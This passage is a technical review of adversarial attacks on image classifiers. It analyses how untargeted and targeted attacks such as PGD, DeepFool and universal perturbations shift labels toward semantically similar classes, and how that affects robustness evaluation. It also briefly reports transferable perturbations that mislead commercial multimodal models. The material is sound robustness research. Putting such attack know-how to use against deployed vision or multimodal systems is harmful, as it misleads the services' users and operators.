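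The stopping rule may also have raised the shares. After every step, the experimenters tried the image on the other six networks and saved the version with the smallest perturbation that fooled them. Such an image has only just crossed into a wrong class, which is likely to be the one the network already ranked second. A longer attack could have moved it further. Uniform noise, Gaussian noise or a change of contrast was also enough to change the label of 9,615 of the 19,025 images on at least one network. Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that many of the transfers are plausible misclassifications rather than adversarial successes.

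They used a PGD budget of 38/255, nearly five times the usual 8/255, to get many transfers. They had found perturbations excessive at 45/255 and above. With a smaller budget, fewer images would transfer, and those would probably be the ones with a similar class close by, so the large budget is not an obvious reason to distrust the high shares. The selection of images is a bigger worry, because the count excludes the 62% of validation images that at least one of the seven networks got wrong, as well as every attack that did not transfer.

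Within these limits, the pattern is stable. The share of canine labels that stayed canine was 85.7% for PGD and 83.2% for Carlini and Wagner's attack, and it ranged from 80.2% to 91.0% across the seven networks. The share of new labels that came from the network's original top five varied much more and was lower on the transformers. For organisms, it fell from 86.8% on AlexNet to 55.6% on the smaller of the two transformers.

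### Attacks that stop early and attacks that keep going

Ozbulak and colleagues stopped both of their attacks as soon as possible, so they could not see much difference between the two. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (Mopuri, Shaj and Babu, 2020) ran seven attacks as their designers intended and found large differences. It tested them on four convolutional networks with 10,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, using a perturbation limit of 10 out of 255 for the attacks that take one.

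Their first measure, FR@K ("fooling rate at rank K"), is the share of images whose original label drops out of the top $K$ after the attack. With $K = 1$, this is the ordinary success rate. The area under the curve of FR@K for $K$ up to 100 gives one number per attack, which is close to 1 if the attack pushes the original label far down the ranking on almost every image.

The second, QI-Wup, uses Wu-Palmer similarity, which rates two words by how specific their nearest common ancestor in WordNet is:

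$$\text{QI-Wup} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \text{Wup}(\text{old label}, \text{new label}) < 0.7\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Averaged over all images, the score is the share of new labels that are far in meaning from the old ones. About 95% of ImageNet label pairs have a similarity below 0.7, so an attack that picked wrong labels at random would score about 0.95. A low score means most new labels are close in meaning to the old ones. Mopuri and colleagues chart the scores for each network and describe how the attacks rank, and the last column follows their ranking.

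| Attack | What it does | Area under FR@K, four networks | Semantic damage (QI-Wup) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | Crosses the nearest class boundary | 0.02 on all four | Lowest |
| Carlini-Wagner variant | Keeps the change as small as possible | 0.02 on all four | Lowest |
| FGSM | Takes one large gradient step | 0.19 to 0.70 | In between |
| PGD | Takes many small steps | 0.68 to 0.83 | In between |
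| I-FGSM-LL | Aims at the least likely label | 0.43 to 0.66 | Highest of the attacks fitted to each image |
| UAP | Adds one fixed pattern to every image | 0.28 to 0.40 | Among the highest |
| GD-UAP | Same, but computes the pattern without data | 0.29 to 0.58 | Among the highest |

DeepFool never pushed the original label below third place in the 10,000 images, and in almost all cases it only swapped the top two labels. The Carlini-Wagner variant did the same, even though Mopuri and colleagues had set it up to make the original label the least likely. They chose a version whose average perturbation was comparable to that of the other attacks, and a stronger version might push the label lower. Both attacks search for the smallest change that works, so continuing after the label has flipped would not serve that goal. PGD pushes the original label far down the ranking because it has a fixed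 number of steps and normally uses all of them.

But a high FR@K doesn't show that the new label is in another category. A classifier can rank fifty other dog breeds above "basenji" for a photograph of a basenji and still label it as a dog. Mopuri and colleagues tested GoogLeNet on 800 photographs from 117 dog classes and found that attacks fitted to each image mostly changed the label from one breed to another. They report more than 85% fooling through such confusion for PGD, but it is unclear from their wording whether this is the share of errors that were breed-to-breed or the overall success rate. If it is the share of errors, it is well above the 11.6% expected by chance and close to the 85.7% that Ozbulak and colleagues found for canines under PGD.

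The universal perturbations, UAP and GD-UAP, cannot adapt to the image, and they push many different images into the same few labels. On GoogLeNet, UAP's labels for all 50,000 validation images covered only 17% of the classes. This makes the chance formula inaccurate, because it assumes that every wrong label is equally likely. If an attack's most common label is a bird, bird photographs will appear to stay in their category simply because that label is common. Testers can correct for this by shuffling the recorded labels among the images, recounting how many images stay in their category, and using that share as the chance rate.

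Even DeepFool sometimes changes a label to one from a different semantic category. In one of Mopuri and colleagues' examples, it made GoogLeNet confuse brain coral with jackfruit. Both have bumpy surfaces, but their Wu-Palmer similarity is only 0.46. To study such cases, they added a third measure, QI-Vis, which uses the similarity between the network's final-layer weights for the two classes instead of WordNet. Of the four networks, ResNet-152 had the lowest semantic damage and the highest visual damage, so semantic and visual similarity don't always coincide.

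Standard attacks therefore vary in how often they preserve the category. DeepFool and other minimal attacks generally do, universal perturbations generally do not, and PGD, the attack that Ehrenberg and colleagues use, falls in between. In the ImageNet test by Shamsabadi and colleagues, the Basic Iterative Method, which is closely related to PGD, kept 59.5% of labels in their original group, compared with about 10% if labels were spread evenly.

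### Cats and dogs on CIFAR-10

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, Hou, Han and Li (2023) ran untargeted 20-step PGD against a normally trained CIFAR-10 network and recorded how the same network labelled the resulting images. It labelled almost half of the dogs as cats and more than 40% of the cats as dogs, whereas an even spread would put 11.1% in each wrong class. The paper gives this finding in a section title, "Untargeted Adversaries are Targeted".

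The title is fair for dogs and cats, but the figures are weaker evidence about whole categories. Errors spread evenly over the nine other labels would give 55.6% of the dogs an animal label. The share that became cats, almost half, is lower than that, so a comparison with chance must also count the dogs labeled as birds, deer, frogs or horses. If the remaining errors were spread evenly over the other eight labels, about three quarters of the dogs would still have an animal label.

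Hou and colleagues trace the preference to the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. Let $z_x$ be the network's internal representation of the image just before the final layer, $w_j$ the final-layer weights for class $j$, and $\sigma_j$ the current probability of that class. For an image of class $i$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = \Big[\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma_j\,(w_j - w_i)\Big]\nabla_x z_x$$

The image moves toward the weights of each wrong class in proportion to $\sigma_j$, so a dog photograph moves mostly toward "cat". If the first step raises the probability of "cat", the next step moves the image toward "cat" more strongly. Hou and colleagues leave out the $-w_i$ because they assume that the network labels clean images perfectly. The omitted term has as much weight as all the wrong classes combined, but the argument depends on the $\sigma_j$, which are the same with or without it. They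 also found that the $w_j$ have nearly equal lengths, so the angle between $z_x$ and $w_j$ determines which class dominates. They call classes at a small angle "hard-class pairs".

Their remedy, self-paced adversarial training (SPAT), gives more weight in the training loss to wrong classes at a small angle and less to the rest. A second term penalises the network if its probabilities for the wrong classes change under attack. After this training, the network classified only 30.6% of the dog images as cats under attack.

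This may not be progress against the preference itself. The normally trained network mislabels nearly every attacked image, so the share of all dogs that it labels as cats is close to the share of mislabeled dogs that it labels as cats. The SPAT network still labels about 58% of attacked test images correctly. If dogs were typical, it would mislabel about 42% of them, and the 30.6% that became cats would be nearly three quarters of those errors. Dogs may well be harder than average, which would lower this estimate. There were fewer errors, but there is no sign that they became less concentrated on cats.

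The accuracy gains need the same caution. Under PGD with 20 steps, SPAT kept 58.3% accuracy and ordinary adversarial training kept 46.7%. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks, the lead shrank from 11.6 points to 1.2. The class-pair weights also contributed less to the gain than the new penalty did. Removing the weights from the accuracy term lowered accuracy under PGD by 0.8 points, while removing the penalty from the robustness term lowered it by 3.4.

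Ehrenberg and colleagues chart the distribution of attacks for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. One chart shows the untargeted attacks that adversarial training prepares a network for, and two others show how adversarially and strategically trained networks fare against semantic opponents. They conclude that adversarial training defends against attacks toward labels that a semantic opponent doesn't want, and so lets through more attacks toward the labels it does want. The charts cover one architecture and one dataset, so they support the claim in the setting where Ehrenberg and colleagues mostly use it, but provide little evidence for other settings.

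All the networks in these counts are several years old. The two transformers that Ozbulak and colleagues tested are the nearest to current designs, and both still classified most of the attacked dog images as dogs. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* includes newer architectures in its more recent transfer results, but it reports only success rates, not which labels the networks chose. Images built to fool ResNet50 fooled the larger ResNet152 55.9% of the time, but ConvNeXt-T only 39.8%, ViT-B/16 31.1% and Swin-B 27.5%. Counting the labels of images that transfer between different designs would therefore leave out most of the images, so attacking each new network directly would be a better test.

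### Whether a wrong dog breed counts as a success

If most successful attacks on dog images only change the predicted breed, the errors behind an earlier result with a success rate near 100% may be fairly harmless. Of the 289,244 transfers that Ozbulak and colleagues collected, 45,089 (15.6%) changed the label from one canine to another. Excluding every error that stayed within organisms or within artefacts would remove 83% of the total.

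Zhao, Dang and Larson (2022), in *The Importance of Image Interpretation*, would discount attacks that only change the label to a closely related one. In their view, an attack on a photograph of a mug succeeds if the classifier outputs "turnip", but not if it outputs "cup". They argue that people don't consider it a mistake to call a basenji a dog. They add that a tester who attacks a commercial service often doesn't know which labels it can output, so an exact match with the ImageNet label may be impossible even without an attack.

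They tested the rule on Google Cloud Vision with 400 ImageNet images, using perturbations of up to 16 out of 255 that they had built on four other networks and aimed at random labels. A human judge compared the service's answers, at most ten per image, with the true label and counted an untargeted success only if none was related to it. The best attack succeeded on 35.0% of images in label detection and 62.5% in object detection. However, 9.75% and 31.5% of the unchanged images also met this criterion, so the attack added about 25 and 31 percentage points. The attack also made the answers less varied, with "art", "painting" and "plant" appearing often, much as the universal perturbations produced certain labels more than others.

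The main objection to counting only unrelated labels as successes is that an attacker may specifically want a similar label. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025), which studies attacks that mislead a classifier with written words, counts every wrong label as a success because mistaking one road sign for another can do harm. Under a rule that treats all road signs as related, turning "stop" into "yield" would be a failed attack, and so would errors that an attacker keeps mild to avoid detection.

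Zhao and colleagues partly anticipate this. They accept that the right standard depends on the use, though their example calls for a stricter rule rather than a looser one. Someone who wants to hide that a photograph shows the inside of their home gains nothing if "bedroom" becomes "living room". They also show that relatedness depends on what matters in the picture. One attacked photograph of an espresso no longer produced any coffee labels but did produce "tableware", so the attack succeeded if the subject was the coffee and failed if it was the cup. A single judge's decisions can't show how often two people would disagree about such cases.

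Each scoring rule amounts to a choice of utility matrix. Zhao and colleagues' rule measures the success of an anti-semantic opponent, and a plain success rate measures that of an untargeted one. Both are valid, but Zhao and colleagues' rule doesn't count the labels a semantic opponent wants as successes, so a defender who expects such an opponent would badly underestimate the damage. Mopuri and colleagues' threshold has the same drawback, although testers can adjust it to the deployment. If testers publish the full table of true labels against new labels, readers can calculate the score for any opponent.

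## How attack strength varies with the target label

A count of wrong labels shows where an attack usually ends up. When Ehrenberg and colleagues ran the untargeted attack on their adversarially trained ResNet18 for CIFAR-10, about 78% of the wrong labels were in the true category, going by the rounded percentages in their chart. If the same errors had been spread evenly across the wrong labels, the figure would have been about 49%. But the count doesn't measure how well the network resists an attacker who needs one particular label. An attacker who wants "truck" will keep pushing the image toward "truck" even where an untargeted attack would have ended at "cat".

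The comparison uses the same network throughout and changes only the attack. The last column of the table below shows how far each attack lowers the network's accuracy from 79.8%, its accuracy on clean images.

| Opponent | Wanted labels per class | Accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 1-hot | 1 | 77.3% | 2.5 |
| Average 1-hot | 1 | 69.9% | 9.9 |
| Anti-semantic | 4 or 6 | 67.4% | 12.4 |
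| Hardest 1-hot | 1 | 59.8% | 20.0 |
| Average 3-hot | 3 | 58.5% | 21.3 |
| Semantic | 3 or 5 | 49.6% | 30.2 |
| Untargeted | 9 | 45.5% | 34.3 |

Opponents with more wanted labels generally do more damage, but which labels they want can matter more than how many. The anti-semantic opponent has at least four wanted labels for every class, yet it does less damage than the hardest opponent that has only one.

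Testing 90 pairs of a true class and a target label is enough to calculate the accuracy against all 3.5 billion 1-hot opponents, because an attack on a photograph of a dog doesn't depend on which label the opponent targets for ships. Every class has the same number of test images, so the accuracy against any 1-hot opponent is the average of ten of these results, one per class. The hardest opponent targets the most reachable label for each class, and the easiest targets the least reachable. The 17.5-point difference in accuracy between them is therefore the average gap, within a class, between the most and least reachable labels.

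This also helps to explain why 3-hot opponents are so much stronger than 1-hot ones. An opponent with three target labels is more likely to have an easy one among them. At least one of three random labels is in the true category 95% of the time for an animal and 76% for a vehicle, compared with 56% and 33% for a single label.

Accuracy under attack also depends heavily on the image's true class. The charts imply that the network kept about 71% accuracy on ships under the semantic attack but only 17% on cats. Some of that gap may come from cats that the network mislabels even without an attack, but the charts don't give clean accuracy for each class, so we can't tell how much. Either way, a defender who cares mostly about one class can't rely on the averages in the table.

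### Counting same-category targets

To test whether categories matter, Ehrenberg and colleagues counted, for each 1-hot opponent in a sample, how many of the ten true classes had a target label in their own category. The count runs from 0 (anti-semantic for every class) to 10 (semantic for every class). Its correlation with accuracy was -0.84, so the networks tended to label fewer images correctly against opponents with more same-category targets. The count alone accounts for roughly 70% of the variation in accuracy between opponents (r² = 0.71). The rest must come from other factors, such as which animal or vehicle is the target.

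The chart plots the accuracy of networks that had undergone strategic training, each attacked by the same opponent it was trained against, not the accuracy of the adversarially trained network in the table above. The correlation is therefore evidence that attacks aimed at same-category targets remain difficult to defend against even if the defender knows exactly which labels the opponent wants. It doesn't directly measure how robust adversarially trained networks are, and the comparison of the two full sets is better evidence for that.

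The sampling may have made the correlation look stronger than it would be among random opponents. For the training experiment that the chart accompanies, Ehrenberg and colleagues divided the 1-hot opponents into ten bins by strength and drew 15 from each. A random 1-hot opponent usually has three to six same-category targets. If the bins were equally wide in accuracy, the sample contained many more of the rare extreme opponents than a random sample would have, which tends to raise a correlation.

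They say that GTSRB and CIFAR-100 gave similar results but provide no figures. On CIFAR-100, a random 1-hot opponent has a same-group target for only about four of the 100 classes. The number of same-group targets would therefore differ so little between two random opponents that it would hardly affect their overall accuracies. A convincing test would need opponents chosen to have many more such targets.

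### The hard set and the easy set

With the full sets of target labels, the adversarially trained ResNet18 kept 49.6% accuracy under the semantic attack and 67.4% under the anti-semantic attack. The semantic attack's drop in accuracy was 88% as large as the untargeted attack's, even though it had fewer than half as many target labels. The anti-semantic attack's drop was 36% as large as the untargeted attack's.

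These figures also allow an estimate of how much the semantic and anti-semantic attacks overlap in the images they succeed on. An image that survives the anti-semantic attack but falls to the untargeted one must have fallen to a label inside its category, since no label outside it was within reach. Such images account for 67.4 − 45.5 = 21.9 points. By the same reasoning, 49.6 − 45.5 = 4.1 points fall only to labels outside the category. The untargeted attack lowers accuracy by 34.3 points in total, so the remaining 8.3 points are images on which both the semantic and anti-semantic attacks succeed.

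The same subtraction works for the other adversarially trained networks that Ehrenberg and colleagues tested, including a vision transformer (ViT):

| Data and network | Lost to the untargeted attack | Only semantic targets work | Only anti-semantic targets work | Both kinds work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 34.3 | 21.9 | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 28.4 | 17.5 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 19.8 | 12.5 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
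| GTSRB, ResNet18 | 37.0 | 19.1 | 1.5 | 16.4 |
| GTSRB, VGG | 36.7 | 19.4 | 3.4 | 13.9 |
| GTSRB, ViT | 32.3 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 12.3 |

The subtraction assumes that each attack causes nearly every error it could, and that images the network mislabels without an attack stay mislabelled under all three. It also assumes that an attack that misses its target label causes no other error, which is the assumption most likely to be wrong. If the anti-semantic attack targets "truck" for an image of a dog but the network labels it "cat", the image still counts as a success for that attack. Such errors would make 21.9 too low, while an anti-semantic attack that missed reachable labels would make it too high.

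In the charts for the semantic attack, only about 1% of all test images ended with a label outside their category, so the 49.6% contains few accidental errors. This check is only partial, and there is no such chart for the anti-semantic attack.

None of this seems likely to reverse the order, because in all six networks more images can be attacked successfully only with semantic targets than only with anti-semantic ones. The ratio is about two on the CIFAR-10 transformer and more than twelve on the GTSRB ResNet18. In this sense, Ehrenberg and colleagues treat semantic opponents as the hard set for the defender and anti-semantic opponents as the easy set.

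The last column matters to a defender who plans to protect against only one of the opponents. If both can attack an image successfully, blocking one opponent's labels still leaves it exposed to the other. This affects few images on CIFAR-10, but on GTSRB it affects more than a third of those on which the untargeted attack succeeds.

### The reversal on CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100, the order reverses, and the anti-semantic attack is stronger. An adversarially trained network with 55.5% clean accuracy kept 40.1% under the semantic attack, 25.6% under the anti-semantic attack and 21.8% under the untargeted attack. The overlap calculation also reverses, with 3.8 points of accuracy lost only to semantic targets, 18.3 only to anti-semantic ones and 11.6 to both.

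The most obvious explanation is the number of target labels. The semantic attack has four per class and lowered accuracy by 15.4 points, while the anti-semantic attack has 95 and lowered it by 29.9. A better search would probably make the reversal larger, because the anti-semantic attack is more likely to have missed errors.

Dividing by the number of labels seems to restore the original order, with 3.9 points per semantic label and 0.3 per anti-semantic one, but the ratio of about 12 overstates the difference. Many labels can work on the same image, and the image counts as lost only once. If "orchid", "bus" and "lamp" would each have worked, two of them add nothing to the total. Each quotient is therefore a lower bound on what an average label would achieve alone, and the bound is probably much looser for 95 labels than for four.

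Ehrenberg and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained VGG on CIFAR-10 with single targets. Its accuracy fell from 67.7% on clean images to an average of 58.3% when the target was semantic and 61.2% when it was anti-semantic.

| Adversarially trained VGG, CIFAR-10 | Semantic | Anti-semantic |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wanted labels | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Points lost to the full set | 21.3 | 10.9 |
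| Points lost per label, by division | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Points lost to a single target, measured | 9.4 | 6.5 |

The ratio estimated by division makes a semantic label 2.2 times as damaging as an anti-semantic one, but the measured ratio is only 1.4. The measured ratio includes stray errors from failed attacks, which make the two kinds of label look more alike, so the true ratio for this network may well lie between 1.4 and 2.2. For CIFAR-100, there is good reason to believe that a same-group label is easier to reach than a random outside one, because the four same-group labels, out of 99 possible targets, work on 46% of the images on which the untargeted attack succeeds, although the factor of 12 should not be taken literally.

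"Hard" can therefore mean two things when the categories differ in size. A hard opponent is one that does more total damage, which on CIFAR-100 is the anti-semantic opponent. A hard label is one that lets an attacker do more damage with that label alone, and the semantic labels are very probably still the hard ones for the defender. On CIFAR-10 the two opponents have almost equally many labels, so both meanings give the same answer.

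The total is useful to a defender who expects an opponent to accept any label outside the category. The defender learns little from it if the opponent wants one specific label, because most of the 95 labels may be nearly useless to that opponent. To isolate the effect of the category, a tester could give the anti-semantic opponent four labels drawn at random from outside it, compare the results with those for the semantic opponent's four labels, and repeat the draw several times.

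### The nearest and the furthest label on ImageNet

A tester can also ignore categories and compare the most similar label with the least similar one. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (Filus and Cruz-Duarte, 2025) does this on ImageNet with four measures of similarity: the Wu-Palmer score from WordNet; BERT and TinyLLAMA, two language models trained on text; and CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions.

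For the three trained models, the procedure is short. The tester feeds in the name of each class, such as "school bus", and gets back a vector $e(c)$. The cosine of the angle between two vectors serves as the similarity of the two classes. For a true class $c_{gt}$, the nearest and furthest targets are

$$c^{+} = \arg\max_{c \neq c_{gt}} \cos\big(e(c_{gt}), e(c)\big), \qquad c^{-} = \arg\min_{c \neq c_{gt}} \cos\big(e(c_{gt}), e(c)\big)$$

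The tester computes both once for every class and stores them in a table. The tester then uses the same targets for every network, whereas the "least likely label" that many attacks use varies with the image and the network.

Filus and Cruz-Duarte tested five attacks on three standard ImageNet networks (MobileNetV2, EfficientNetV2-B0 and ResNet50V2). The figures below are the share of images that received exactly the target label, averaged over the three networks.

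| Attack | CLIP: nearest | CLIP: furthest | WordNet: nearest | WordNet: furthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one gradient step | 19% | under 1% | 19% | 3% |
| SPSA, estimates the gradient from outputs | 26% | under 1% | 28% | 5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 34% | 4% | 33% | 13% |
| MIM, many steps with momentum | 98% | 92% | 98% | 98% |
| PGD, many steps | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

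The target label's similarity to the original label strongly affects the success rates of the three attacks that often fail, but barely affects those of the two that nearly always succeed. The Carlini-Wagner attack's low success rates are surprising, given its success against defensive distillation, and may reflect the settings rather than the method.

The target label affected PGD's success in the CIFAR-10 results but not in Filus and Cruz-Duarte's, because the networks differed. Filus and Cruz-Duarte used standard pretrained networks, and a strong attack can push an undefended network to almost any label. On CIFAR-10, too, the normally trained ResNet18 kept 0.0% accuracy against both the semantic and the anti-semantic opponent. A difference between hard and easy sets can appear only when the attack is near its limit, either because the attack is weak or because adversarial training has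 made the network resistant.

With CLIP's targets, FGSM changed the label of about 90% of the images whether it aimed at the nearest or the furthest class. However, it changed the label to the target class on 19% of images when aiming at the nearest class and almost never when aiming at the furthest. Measuring only accuracy would have missed this difference.

#### How well each source picks its targets

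The four sources did not choose equally well. Averaged over all attacks and networks, the success rates were:

| Source of similarity | Nearest target | Furthest target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 55.6% | 43.8% | 11.9 points |
| CLIP | 55.3% | 39.2% | 16.1 points |
| BERT | 47.7% | 40.7% | 7.0 points |
| TinyLLAMA | 45.9% | 39.9% | 6.0 points |

WordNet and CLIP were about equally good at finding an easy target, and the two text-only models were worse. All three trained models found distant targets that were harder to reach than those WordNet found. Filus and Cruz-Duarte attribute this to WordNet's tree structure, which gives many distant pairs the same score, so the choice among them depends on how the software sorts ties. Including PGD in the averages shrinks every gap in the table, because the target made no difference for PGD.

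They also looked for a way to judge a source of target labels before running any attack. Their measure compares the attacked network's weights for each class and ranks the other classes by distance from the true one. When they computed it on the target labels alone, without images, it largely agreed with the distances they measured after the attacks. For instance, TinyLLAMA's "nearest" labels were the furthest from the true class in both versions. Someone drawing up a list of categories could use the measure as a quick first check of whether the network separates the classes as the list does. However, it covers only the nearest and furthest classes, and the border of a category usually falls somewhere between them.

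### Labels that are difficult from everywhere

How difficult a label is to reach depends on more than its similarity to the true class. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) describes a targeted attack that uses CLIP to build the perturbation and then applies it to other networks. On CIFAR-100, the attack succeeded on a ResNet 95.3% of the time with "bicycle" as the target but only 14.6% with "road". On four other networks, it succeeded at least 85% of the time with "bicycle" and at most 26.5% with "road".

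The paper's explanation is that a network recognises some classes by robust features, such as colours or other broad, slowly varying patterns, which are difficult to imitate with a small perturbation. If so, "road" would be a poor target even when the true class is closely related to it. A semantic attacker who wants only such labels could be weaker than an anti-semantic attacker who wants "bicycle". Comparing whole categories averages this effect out only if each contains a fair mix of easy and hard targets, which is not obvious for groups of five labels.

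### Larger images and larger models

CIFAR images are tiny, and how much harder it is to force a particular label than any wrong label may depend on image size. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution photographs to several sizes, changing the number of pixels but keeping the content the same. They looked for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that achieved a fixed success rate. As image size increased, both targeted and untargeted attacks became easier, and the initially small gap between them narrowed.

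They also give a theoretical explanation based on concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any region that fills at least half of the space. The wrong labels together usually fill that much, so an untargeted attack needs only a small change to the image. A single target label fills much less, but expanding its region by a limited distance brings it up to half, and the same result then applies. The extra distance per pixel becomes negligible as the number of pixels grows.

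The theory requires images of each class to spread fairly evenly through the space, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real classes occupy regions that shrink exponentially as resolution rises. The researchers therefore leave open whether the geometry or the network design explains their measurements.

If the measurements hold for adversarially trained networks like those in the CIFAR-10 tests, the difference between hard and easy target labels should be smaller on larger photographs. However, some target classes still needed much larger changes than others, so a small average gap can hide a few well-protected labels. A small difference in distance can also produce a large difference in accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget if many images lie just inside or just outside that budget.

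The evidence for the newest large models is indirect. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) used a budget of 16/255 to attack models that describe images in words. The goal was to make each model describe a chosen target image instead of the real one, and a language model judged whether the two descriptions matched. The attack succeeded on an average of 75.0% of image pairs across six commercial models and 66.7% across five newer ones, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6.

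In a separate analysis of 12 models, the successful pairs were more similar than the failed ones on every model, as measured by CLIP. The differences were small, and the paper does not claim that similarity caused the successes. These models have no fixed list of labels, so the result cannot be converted into accuracies against semantic and anti-semantic opponents.

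## Why similar labels are easier to reach

A target label is easier to reach if it requires a smaller change to the image's pixels. If a classifier gives a photograph of a dog its highest logit for "dog", a slightly lower one for "cat" and a much lower one for "truck", then "cat" looks like the easier target, but the logits alone don't determine how large a change each label requires. For a linear classifier, the size of that change has an exact formula. For a deep network, the formula is only approximate, but it still explains several of the results so far.

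### The distance to a label

A linear classifier computes the logit of class $i$ as $f_i(x) = w_i \cdot x + b_i$, where $w_i$ contains one weight for every pixel value. Let $y$ be the true class and $t$ the target. The true class starts with a lead of $f_y(x) - f_t(x)$, and a perturbation $\delta$ reduces that lead by $(w_t - w_y)\cdot\delta$.

Under an $L_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the attacker does best to change each pixel value by $+\varepsilon$ wherever the target has the larger weight and by $-\varepsilon$ wherever the true class does. Every pixel value then reduces the lead by $\varepsilon$ times the absolute difference between the two weights. The sum of these absolute differences is the $L_1$ norm of $w_y - w_t$, so the target draws level at a distance of

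$$d(y,t) = \frac{f_y(x) - f_t(x)}{\lVert w_y - w_t \rVert_1}$$

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derives the formula for perturbations measured by Euclidean length, with the Euclidean norm in the denominator, and then extends it to other norms, including this one.

Suppose the dog photograph has the following gaps and norms, and the budget is the usual 8/255, or 0.031:

| Target | Logit gap | Norm of the weight difference | Distance | Within the budget? |
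|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.2 | 40 | 0.030 | Yes, just |
| Truck | 4.8 | 80 | 0.060 | No |

A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so a norm of 40 means the weights for "dog" and "cat" differ by only about 0.013 on average.

Similarity between labels reduces the norm, which makes the attack harder. "Dog" and "cat" have similar weights, so a change to the pixels tends to raise or lower both logits together. The norm for "cat" is half that for "truck", which by itself would make "cat" twice as far away. "Cat" is closer only because its gap is a quarter as large. If the gap for "cat" were 2.4, both labels would be 0.060 away. With its actual gap of 1.2 but a norm of 10, "cat" would be 0.12 away, twice as far as "truck". Similarity therefore helps the attacker only if it shrinks the gap by a larger factor than the norm.

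The formula also understates the difficulty of some targets. It gives the perturbation at which "truck" and "dog" have equal scores, but the attack still fails if "cat" scores higher than both. A perturbation of 0.060 aimed at "truck" could raise "cat" by as much as 0.060 × 40 = 2.4 relative to "dog", and "cat" needs only 1.2 to match "dog". If "cat" then had the highest score, the attacker would need a larger perturbation, so 0.060 is a lower bound for "truck". An untargeted attacker doesn't have this problem, because any label that scores higher than "dog" will do. For a linear classifier, the smallest of the nine distances is exactly the size of the perturbation that attacker needs.

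Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe this geometrically. The images that a linear classifier labels "dog" fill a region with flat sides, and each side is a boundary with another class. The region may not border a distant class, because other classes lie in between.

### From weights to gradients

A deep network's logits are not linear in the pixel values, so the boundaries curve and nobody can compute the exact distance in practice. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, replace each logit with its straight-line approximation around the image. The formula then keeps its form, with gradients in place of weights:

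$$\tilde d(i,j) = \frac{|f_i(x) - f_j(x)|}{\lVert \nabla_x f_i(x) - \nabla_x f_j(x) \rVert_q}$$

The norm $q$ is the $L_1$ norm for an $L_\infty$ perturbation budget and the Euclidean norm for a Euclidean budget.

The gap in the numerator is a difference between outputs, and the distance is the size of a change to the input. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) calls the gap the "logit margin" and the distance the "margin". A confident network, with a large gap, can still be easy to attack if its gradient is also large. With a gap of 4.8 and a gradient norm of 400, the target is only 0.012 away. This is closer than "cat" in the example, even though the gap is four times as large as the one for "cat".

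The approximation gets worse as the image moves away from its starting point. *Neural Expansion* (2026) derives a distance along a chosen direction that includes this error as an extra term in the numerator. The error matters most for nearby labels. If curvature reduces both gaps in the example by 0.6, "cat" is 0.015 away instead of 0.030, while "truck" only moves from 0.060 to 0.053. If curvature adds 0.6 instead, "cat" is 0.045 away and no longer within the budget. The formula is therefore better for comparing labels than for predicting whether a particular attack will succeed.

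### How DeepFool finds the nearest boundary

DeepFool handles the curvature by repeating the linear calculation:

1. For every wrong class, compute the logit gap to the original label and the difference between the two gradients at the current image.
2. Divide each gap by the norm of its gradient difference, and select the class with the smallest result.
3. Move the image just far enough to close that gap, according to the straight-line approximation.
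4. If the label hasn't changed, return to step 1 with the new image.

In the $L_\infty$ version, step 3 raises or lowers every pixel value by the same amount, depending on the sign of the gradient difference. The selected class can change between rounds. Because the process often stops exactly on the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues enlarge the final perturbation by 2% to push the image across.

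DeepFool is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation, although its developers believe it comes close. It came closer than the single-step FGSM. On a CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's average perturbation was 2.3% of the image's Euclidean length, compared with 12% for FGSM. On GoogLeNet, it was 0.19%, compared with 4.7%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FGSM, which changes every pixel value by the same amount and isn't designed to keep the perturbation's Euclidean length small.

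DeepFool also provides a rough check on whether the gap or the norm matters more. The second-ranked label always has the smallest gap, but if the norms varied a lot between labels, the nearest boundary would often belong to a lower-ranked label. Mopuri and colleagues found that DeepFool almost always just swaps the top two labels, so the norm seldom changes which boundary is nearest, at least in normally trained ImageNet networks.

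One likely reason is that the norms don't vary much. Mopuri and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between GoogLeNet's final-layer weight vectors for each pair of classes, and 95% of the values were below 0.1. For two vectors of equal length $v$ at an angle $\phi$, the difference has length

$$\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert_2 = v\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\phi}$$

This is $1.41v$ for two unrelated classes with a cosine of 0, and $1.24v$ for a fairly similar pair with a cosine of 0.23. The denominator is only 12% smaller for the similar pair, so the similar label is closer if its gap is more than 12% smaller. The calculation assumes that GoogLeNet's vectors have nearly equal lengths, as Hou and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. It also applies only to the final layer. The gradient with respect to the pixels also passes through the earlier layers, which can stretch some directions more than others.

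The denominator may also explain why some labels, such as "road" on CIFAR-100, are hard to reach from every class. If small pixel changes barely affect a label's logit, that logit's gradient contributes little to the norm, whichever class the attacker starts from.

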